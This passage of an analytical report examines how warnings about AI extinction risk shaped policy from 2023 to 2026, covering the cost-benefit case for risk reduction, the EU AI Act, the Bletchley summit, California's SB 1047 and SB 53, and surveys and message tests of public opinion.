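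They define a global catastrophe as any event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly over the century, that risk is about 1.85% per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, and some Americans will die of other causes first, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

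Shulman and Thornley then consider a programme that would cost the United States $400 billion over ten years and, they assume, cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. American agencies work out the value of saving a life from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. Shulman and Thornley use that figure, the lowest in the Department of Transportation's range.

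| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death (0.1 points × 5/9) | 0.055 points |
| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |

The benefit to Americans alone exceeds the $400 billion cost. About 80% of the total benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

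The calculation depends heavily on the 0.1 points. On the cautious assumptions in the table, the programme pays for itself only if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.06 points. To support their figure, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like this one, and judge it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. That may well be right, but it is a judgement. Ord's estimates are also judgements, and Shulman and Thornley call those for AI the most speculative. Cost-benefit analysis therefore avoids the dispute about future people but still depends on disputed probabilities.

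Some longtermists denied that their view would require such sacrifices. Many moral theories limit what a government may force people to give up, even for a much larger benefit to others. Shulman and Thornley answered that officials cannot use such theories to work out how much to spend on a given reduction in risk, but can use cost-benefit analysis to do so.

They gave longtermism a limited role. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, where a few survivors could later rebuild civilisation. They argued that longtermists should try to persuade people to pay more, but should not press governments, even in private, to spend more than people are willing to pay. That restriction answers Cremer and Kemp's fear that a small group might use the state to impose its own ethics.

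Using wages to measure how people value risk does not give citizens the say that Cremer and Kemp wanted. An official can learn from wages how much extra pay roofers want for a slightly higher chance of a fall without ever asking them what they think of AI. Paul Slovic's work on dread suggests that their attitudes to the two risks might differ a good deal.

The method also suits some remedies better than others. Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion of their programme, with more than 90% for biological threats and at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They do not calculate the costs and benefits of slowing AI down, and they mention very cautious regulation of technology mainly as a burden that a strong longtermist policy might impose.

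Politicians have little reason to fund protection against disasters that voters seldom think about, so even the spending Shulman and Thornley recommend would need public attention. They wanted longtermists to use their own time and money to draw that attention to the danger, which most people who worried about AI had avoided doing for two decades.

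## Public warnings about AI and the first government responses, 2023–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported an estimate that 100 million people used it in January 2023. Some researchers had argued for years about whether to tell the public about advanced AI, and now much of the public had tried it. Between March and May 2023, several of these researchers issued warnings that made news around the world. By early November, the American president had signed an order on AI and the British prime minister had hosted a summit.

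The warnings were one of several possible influences on the policies. Officials had also seen ChatGPT, and the companies building AI were talking to governments in private. Letters and speeches document some of the influence. A theory of agenda-setting can help explain the rest. Agenda-setting is the process by which officials come to treat some problems, and not others, as needing a decision.

### Kingdon's streams and Downs's cycle

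In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that mostly flow separately. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that a proposal has a chance when the three streams meet during a "policy window", which may close quickly. "Policy entrepreneurs" put time and money into a favourite proposal and try to attach it to whatever problem officials are worried about. A crisis, an accident or the entrepreneurs themselves can open a window, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

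Before ChatGPT, officials had no visible problem to address, voters rarely mentioned AI risk, and campaigners had no definite law to ask for. ChatGPT changed the first two conditions at the same time. By then specialists also had some proposals, such as outside audits and tracking the computing power that companies use to train their models.

A weakness of Kingdon's theory is that anyone looking back at a new law can find a problem, a policy and some politics. DeLeo and colleagues, who favour his approach, acknowledge complaints that many studies apply it loosely, using his vocabulary but not his definitions. The theory is more useful for explaining failures, because it leads researchers to ask which stream was missing.

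Kingdon studied how a proposal gets its chance, while the economist Anthony Downs had written in 1972 about how long public attention lasts. In his article, much of which appears in *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a problem passes through five stages. At first only experts and interest groups worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that somebody can fix it. In the third stage people realise that a solution would cost a lot and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth they become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another problem takes its place. In the last stage the issue gets only occasional attention, but any agencies and programmes the government has set up by then usually survive.

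Downs thought this happened to problems with three features. Most people do not suffer from them directly, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from their causes, and they are not exciting enough to hold attention for long. Extinction from AI has the first feature in an extreme form, since nobody has suffered from it yet. It also has the second, since millions of people like using chatbots and a few companies hope to make fortunes from them. Extinction is an exciting idea, but a newspaper can't report it as news every week. Downs's theory therefore predicts a burst of alarm that fades unless something renews it.

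*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his claim about institutions. Peters and Hogwood recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. This activity rose and fell in cycles, peaking during or just after the height of public concern, but did not return to its old level. In five areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak decade, including defence and welfare, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. These counts don't measure whether the organisations did any good, but they give campaigners a reason to push for new institutions while the public is still paying attention.

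### Four warnings in ten weeks

The first of the 2023 warnings, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March and reached the press a week later. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter was far bolder than the institute's 2015 one, and it gave a democratic reason for stopping, which was that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It also proposed policies, including new regulators, audits, liability for harm and oversight of large pools of computing power.

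More than 31,000 people eventually signed. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, started xAI that year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. In an article for TIME on 29 March, which *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* excerpts at length, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training. He had once worried that frightening the public would alienate the laboratories, but he now took hope from friends' reports that people outside the field, on first hearing of the danger, thought that perhaps nobody should build the technology.

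Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a gathering place for people worried about AI, disagreed about whether the article would do harm. One predicted that they would lose credibility with people who liked AI but cared about safety. Another sent it to four friends from outside the field. One friend favoured a drastic slowdown, and another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. Four friends are a small sample, but this reader had at least asked people instead of guessing what the public would think.

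The article reached the White House within a day. *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records a reporter asking about the pause letter on 30 March and then reading out Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die". People laughed. Jean-Pierre replied several times that a "comprehensive process" was under way, and pointed to a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that the administration had published the previous October. The exchange is evidence that the warnings got attention quickly and that some of the policy work came before them.

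Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced on 1 May that he had left Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he wanted to talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". Unlike Yudkowsky, he had helped create the technology and had nothing obvious to gain by attacking it.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories from the field. The signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the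 organisers hoped to bring the risk further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people regard as respectable.

In Kingdon's terms, the statement defined a problem but proposed no policy. That helps explain why company executives could sign it after ignoring the pause letter. It also let each government decide for itself what policies should follow.

### The European Parliament's reply

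The pause letter's influence is clearest in Brussels. Since 2021 the European Union had been negotiating an AI Act that sorted uses of AI by risk. That approach did not suit foundation models, the large systems behind products like ChatGPT, because people can use them for almost anything. On 17 April twelve members of the European Parliament (2023), including the two leading the work on the Act, published a reply to the letter. They rejected its "more alarmist statements" but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised to add rules for foundation models to the Act, and asked the presidents of the United States and the European Commission to call a global summit.

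The members writing the law named the letter and said what they would do, so its influence is documented. It is harder to say how much the letter changed. The members mentioned the arrival of powerful AI, and the public's access to it, before they mentioned the letter, and national governments had already proposed some provisions on general-purpose AI in 2022. The letter probably made the rules more urgent and more ambitious, but some version of them would very likely have existed without it.

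The promise nearly failed that November, when France, Germany and Italy, which had AI companies of their own to protect, proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding rules. The negotiators kept the binding rules but reduced them. The Act became law in 2024, and since August 2025 it has required companies with the most capable models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act went further towards binding law than any other government response to the 2023 warnings.

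### Bletchley and the British institute

A week before his summit, British prime minister Rishi Sunak quoted the whole extinction statement to explain why he was acting, in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He also told people not to lose sleep over the risk, which some experts thought would never arise. He said he was acting anyway because so many of the biggest developers were giving the warning themselves, in a passage reproduced in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*.

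The order of events makes the statement look less decisive. In April, the government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. On 24 May, six days before the statement, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records. All three then signed the statement. When broadcasters asked Sunak about the reports of extinction risk, he cited that meeting as evidence that the government was already looking at the risk, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He announced the summit in early June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was also a government adviser, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

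So private meetings and expert advice were having an effect at the same time as public letters, and some of the same people were involved in both. The statement gave Sunak a reason he could cite publicly. In his speech he was trying to calm voters, and nothing in it suggests that he was responding to them. In April the European members had asked Washington and the Commission for a summit, but there is no sign that Sunak took the idea from them.

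The AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, was open only to invited governments, companies and researchers. More than 100 trade unions, charities and other critics signed a letter calling the summit a missed opportunity that shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. A citizens' panel held around the same time had no part in the official talks. Keeping the meeting small did make it easier to include China and the United States. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The non-binding declaration acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

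Several companies also agreed to let governments test their models, again voluntarily. A scientific report commissioned by governments and led by Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, appeared in January 2025. By the Paris summit a month later, attention had moved from safety to investment, much as Downs would have expected. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration.

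The British institute lasted better. Sunak had announced it as the first of its kind in the speech that quoted the extinction statement, according to The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023). It grew out of the April taskforce, hired technical staff and began testing companies' models. It survived Sunak's defeat in the 2024 election, though the new government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. This fits the pattern Peters and Hogwood described, in which an organisation outlives the excitement that produced it. But the institute had no legal power to stop a company from releasing a model. Before winning the election, Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

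### Closed forums and an executive order in Washington

Chuck Schumer, the US Senate's Democratic majority leader, chose to educate senators before asking them to legislate. Between September and December 2023, he and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums, closed to the press and public. More than 60 senators attended the first. The guests included Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Bill Gates, union leaders and civil rights advocates. Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and all of them raised their hands.

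Schumer gave the usual defence of closed deliberation, that people speak more frankly and learn more without cameras. Senators in both parties objected. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complained that billionaires were lobbying Congress behind closed doors and that senators could not question them aloud. Josh Hawley, a Republican, refused to attend what he called a giant cocktail party for big technology companies. Senators could already question experts under oath at public hearings, and Altman had testified at one in May.

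The objection to the guest list applies more to the first forum than to the whole series, which included more than 150 people. The eighth forum, in December, was partly about "doomsday scenarios". MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part, five years after his institute decided to keep most of its research private. Schumer's office published written statements from participants, so outsiders could read some of the arguments but not the replies.

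The forums led to little legislation. In May 2024 Schumer's group published a "roadmap" that recommended $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and left most questions of regulation to Senate committees. A coalition of advocacy groups responded with a "shadow report" in which it accused the senators of giving industry what it wanted. It is hard to prove that the closed format caused this result, because Congress has also failed to regulate technology companies after many open hearings. But holding the forums in private made the accusation impossible to refute. The forums also took up the months when attention to AI was greatest, and ended without a bill for senators to vote on.

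President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, a scale just above the largest models of the day, and to share the results of their safety tests. It also covered discrimination, privacy, workers and fraud. Two days later the administration announced a US AI safety institute.

The reporting rule resembled the pause letter's demand for oversight of powerful systems and large pools of computing power, but this is weak evidence that the letter influenced it, because researchers had been proposing such thresholds for some time. The White House's answer in March that a process was under way, and the voluntary safety promises it obtained from seven companies in July, also suggest that the rule grew out of a longer process. The closest thing to direct evidence of Biden's own fears is a remark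 by Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain, and that if he had not already been worried, he saw plenty more to worry about. As with Reagan and *The Day After*, the film seems to have added to a worry Biden already had.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Executive orders need no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and a successor can cancel it just as quickly. The American institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which omits the word "safety".

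### California's SB 1047

California provided the best test of whether public support could overcome industry lobbying. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety had written the extinction statement, which proposed no policy, and its lobbying arm was now one of the bill's sponsors. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper by a sceptic, describes the bill as aimed largely at hypothesised existential risks.

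It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could sue a company whose model caused, for example, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage through an attack on critical infrastructure.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and several large investors opposed the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi and some other California Democrats in Congress, who thought it would hurt innovation. Hinton, Bengio, Musk and the main actors' union supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins at the end of August.

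The bill's supporters and opponents described it differently in their polls. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if they caused catastrophic harm without taking appropriate precautions. In late August, 70% supported it and 13% opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce told respondents that the bill would create a state agency to determine how companies could develop AI, might cost small startups tens of millions of dollars in fines, and could drive jobs out of the state. In that poll, 28% supported it and 46% opposed it.

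The Chamber's question was more misleading, because hardly any small startup spends $100 million on training one model. But the institute's question left out any mention of costs. Few people had read the bill, so both polls mainly measured respondents' reactions to the description they had just heard. Neither poll measured how much the issue mattered to them. A Californian might sincerely support safety tests but never consider them when voting, and Pepper Culpepper found that business usually gets its way on issues voters treat like this.

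Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This was an odd reason to side with companies that wanted less regulation, since it implied that the law should cover more models. It also fit poorly with a law he signed a year later, which concentrated on the largest models too.

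That law, SB 53, began with a panel of experts whom Newsom had asked for advice when he vetoed the first bill, SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, helped lead the panel. It published a draft, took public comments, and recommended in June 2025 that companies disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener rewrote his new bill to match, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

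| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Safety incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for such companies. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and the rest of the industry opposed it much less strongly than the first bill.

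Lobbying probably mattered a good deal to the veto. The timing fits, and the new law dropped the duties that companies had most disliked. But Newsom does not say so in any document, and the contest was not simply between the public and lobbyists, since the bill's supporters included a professional lobbying group, a rival AI company and the world's richest man. Favourable polls did not save the bill, but Wiener kept the proposal alive until an expert panel had made a version of it acceptable. This is close to Kingdon's picture of a policy entrepreneur waiting for the next policy window.

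### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some of the strongest opposition to the warnings came from people who also wanted AI regulated. The pause letter's first footnote cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Within days, four of the paper's listed authors publicly objected that the letter focused on imaginary powerful minds and neglected harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and reproducing prejudice. In June, *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI was already causing trouble. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, quotes its judgement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

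The critics argued that attention is limited, so worry about extinction displaces worry about biased hiring software. They also argued that this displacement suits AI companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than their present conduct. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, denied that anyone had to choose between these concerns. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he said governments should confront the risk of extinction as well as misinformation and malicious use.

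In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated various outcomes.

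The headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | Repeat in Study 3 |
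|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true, three or four would pass the usual test of significance by luck, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Only the rise of 0.18 remained significant after the correction. The fall of 0.42, the one result that supports the critics, missed the threshold very narrowly and did not recur among the 4,800 people in Study 3. Participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

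This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make people forget about bias and job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites it to support the broader claim that one worry about AI generally strengthens another. The rise in Study 1 gives that claim some support, but the later results are too weak to establish it. Hoes made a more cautious claim in the University of Zurich announcement, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

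The experiments also cannot show what happens in a legislature or a newsroom. A participant can give both kinds of danger high ratings, but a Senate committee with one free afternoon must choose between superintelligence and hiring software, and an editor has only one front page. The participants also answered right after reading, so the study cannot detect any effect of months of coverage. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that such narratives influence government agendas, funding and regulation, which a survey of the public does not measure.

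Government actions offer mixed, indirect evidence on the critics' argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Biden's executive order and the European AI Act both covered discrimination as well as dangerous models. In the same month that Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed bills against deceptive election videos and the unauthorised copying of actors' voices, so the California bills that became law addressed present harms. Britain fits the critics' argument better. The Bletchley summit concentrated on the most advanced models, and when the government renamed its AI institute in 2025, it said the institute would not work on bias. But by then the institute's stated priorities were crime and national security, so talk of extinction was at most partly to blame.

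The argument about companies' interests comes in two versions, and the events of 2024 fit the second better. The first is that executives warned of catastrophe because they wanted strict licences that only large companies could afford, a familiar route to regulatory capture. Altman did propose licences to the Senate in May 2023, but in 2024 OpenAI and Google opposed a California bill that was aimed at catastrophe and covered only the richest developers. The second is that executives liked the warnings because they made the technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. Executives had signed a one-sentence statement that proposed no policy before their companies opposed the bill. This version does not explain why Hinton gave up his job to speak, or why many academics with nothing to sell also signed.

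The motives behind the warnings do not determine whether the danger is real or likely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that the level of political concern about extinction calls for a correspondingly strong argument, and that its supporters have yet to provide one. Someone could accept all of Hoes and Gilardi's findings and still think that governments were giving the subject too much time.

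## Surveys and citizens' panels on AI risk, 2023–2026

What voters want should partly determine how much time governments spend on the risk of extinction from AI. Pollsters have asked voters about this in many ways since early 2023. A few organisers have instead brought citizens together to hear and discuss evidence before answering.

### Voters and experts compared

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms in seven classes: economic, ethical, misuse, accident, geopolitical, environmental and existential. They defined experts as people who had published at one of three leading machine learning conferences in the previous three years.

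Voters and experts both thought existential harms much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but worse if they happened. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did, and were especially worried about terrorists and others misusing AI. More voters than experts wanted to slow AI development, while experts were more willing to maintain or increase its pace.

Asked who should manage the risks, more than half of each group chose a single answer that combined international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs. About 26% of voters, the more worried group, chose technology companies, compared with 15% of experts. Voters had less faith than experts in national governments.

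The expert data are weaker than the voter data. The researchers emailed 8,000 people and offered a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work, but only 1.5% took part. Those who did may have had unusual opinions, and writing papers on machine learning does not make someone an expert on terrorism or war. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors say they cannot tell whether the voters were too alarmed or the experts too relaxed.

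In a larger comparison published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts. It found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026) also describes wide gaps on employment, the economy and healthcare. But a majority of both groups in Pew's survey worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

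Officials can thus learn from the surveys that voters want more regulation and slower development, but they can learn little about how much economic growth or medical progress voters would give up for it, because pollsters seldom asked.

### Worry without priority

In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten humanity's future, according to Meyer's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023). In August 2025, 67% said that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). The questions were different, so the six-point gap does not measure a rise. The share of Americans worried about the increased use of AI is a better guide to the trend. It rose from 68% in 2023 to 73% in June 2026, according to The Star's *Half of Americans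 fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

Far fewer people mention AI unprompted. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. It estimated that 9% would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and 37% for pandemics. Many people who tell pollsters that AI threatens humanity had probably not been thinking about it before they were asked.

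AI may have become a more prominent public concern since then. GZERO Media (2026) reported a June survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration. But someone worried only about losing a job to AI would count towards that third. All of these polls predate the public alarm of September 2026.

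The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI, surveyed five countries in 2025 and found that people expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention. Many specialists fear that AI will instead help somebody engineer a pandemic. A reader of *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a short post about the result, suggested that respondents were thinking of better medicine for the next Covid, in which case the public and the specialists were answering different questions.

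### How a reminder changes judgements about extinction

In the 1980s the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than that between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends humanity's future. He predicted that most people would disagree.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested the prediction in 2019, replacing the 99% with 80% and the wars with an unspecified catastrophe. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert 2019) reports that, as predicted, a large majority saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% than between that catastrophe and extinction. This is the natural answer for anyone counting immediate deaths, since with eight billion people alive, the catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion and extinction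 would kill another 1.6 billion.

The researchers then reminded some participants to consider the long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from losing everyone. Significantly more of these participants said the step to extinction was the greater one. When the researchers also said that survivors would have an extraordinarily long and good future, a clear majority gave this answer.

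Participants could have worked out everything in the reminder for themselves. Schubert concludes that lay judgements about extinction may be unstable, partly because most people have not thought much about the subject. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base policy on a poll, because an official could get a result that supported spending heavily on extinction risks, or ignoring them, by adding or removing two sentences.

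Answers to polls on AI also vary with wording. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* reports that 51% of people had confidence in "narrow" AI such as translation software and spam filters, but that confidence fell when they heard terms like "super intelligence". Wilson, who argues for more public outreach, cites one poll in which 22% of respondents thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and another, by YouGov, in which 44% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause extinction. The 50-year limit in the first poll may explain much of the gap.

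### Is extinction the wrong message?

Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala, who work for Seismic, and their colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that campaigners should stop opening with extinction and talk about jobs and children instead. They accept that extinction is possible and want the public to press for rules that would reduce the risk. But they say that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They concede that no experiment has shown that these habits explain reactions to AI.

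A study in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

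This method forces people to rank the messages, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. Each theme's score also rests on only three sentences, so a single unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues also overstate the result in their summary by calling existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

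A British research group, Social Change Lab, reached a similar conclusion by another method. It had proposed experiments in Britain and the United States in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. For the British trial, published in March 2026, it randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. These scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. Extinction was the weakest theme in both tests, but the strongest theme differed.

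Some campaigners support the same conclusion with a claim they attribute to Seismic, that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as warnings of extinction multiplied. But Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, and one survey cannot show a change over two years, so the 67% presumably came from an earlier survey. Unless both surveys used the same question in the same countries, the fall could be an effect of wording. Seismic did not mention any such fall when it announced its results in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Four months later, Trippenbach and colleagues cited Seismic's survey among others as evidence that concern about loss of control was holding steady at around 60%. The claim should not be used as evidence until someone produces matching questions from the two surveys.

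A public event at Harvard in March 2026 provided evidence that talk of extinction can persuade people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI might kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same anonymous survey before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Views changed most among people who knew least about the subject.

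| Previous familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts came from only two people. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement. The speaker and his interviewer wrote the study, and they measured opinions within minutes of the talk, when some people may have wanted to be polite.

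The two sides measure different things. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, like the Harvard survey, suggest that warnings of extinction change what people believe. The message tests suggest that such warnings do little to get people to sign a petition or write to a politician. Both findings can be true, since someone may accept that a danger is real but see nothing useful to do about it.

The message tests are the better evidence for a campaigner who needs to recruit many supporters. They don't show whether people recruited through worries about children would go on to support rules for the most powerful models. Trippenbach and colleagues hope they would, because independent audits and safety tests before release could address both problems, but admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. The tests also don't help someone who wants to inform people, such as a researcher who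 believes that AI may end human life, because talking about jobs would not convey that belief.

### How a mini-public works

A mini-public is meant to show what people would think about a subject after learning about it, which a poll cannot do.

First, a decision-maker writes the remit, the question the group will answer. Organisers then post invitations to thousands of randomly chosen addresses. They hold a second lottery among those who accept, weighted so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. For Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, organisers sent 30,000 letters to fill 110 places.

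The members then hear evidence. An advisory board, ideally including people who disagree with one another, chooses the speakers and checks the briefing papers, and members can question the speakers or ask for others. They discuss the evidence at small tables, each with a trained facilitator who stops confident talkers from taking over. Finally, they draft recommendations and vote on them. A good report gives the votes for and against, because discussion often leaves people divided. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports that residents of Montréal who discussed their ratings of city streets moved closer together on some criteria but not all.

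In the last step, officials should reply to each recommendation and give reasons for any they reject. The law requires the parliament of Belgium's small German-speaking region to do this. Elsewhere it usually depends on a politician's promise. President Macron said he would pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", but he immediately rejected three and weakened many others.

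### Four exercises on AI

The People's Panel on AI met in London during the week of the 2023 Bletchley summit. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, recruited its 11 members by lot. They attended public talks on AI, questioned experts and agreed on seven recommendations, including an international body to govern AI and help for workers whose jobs would change. The government had not asked for their advice and had no duty to respond to it.

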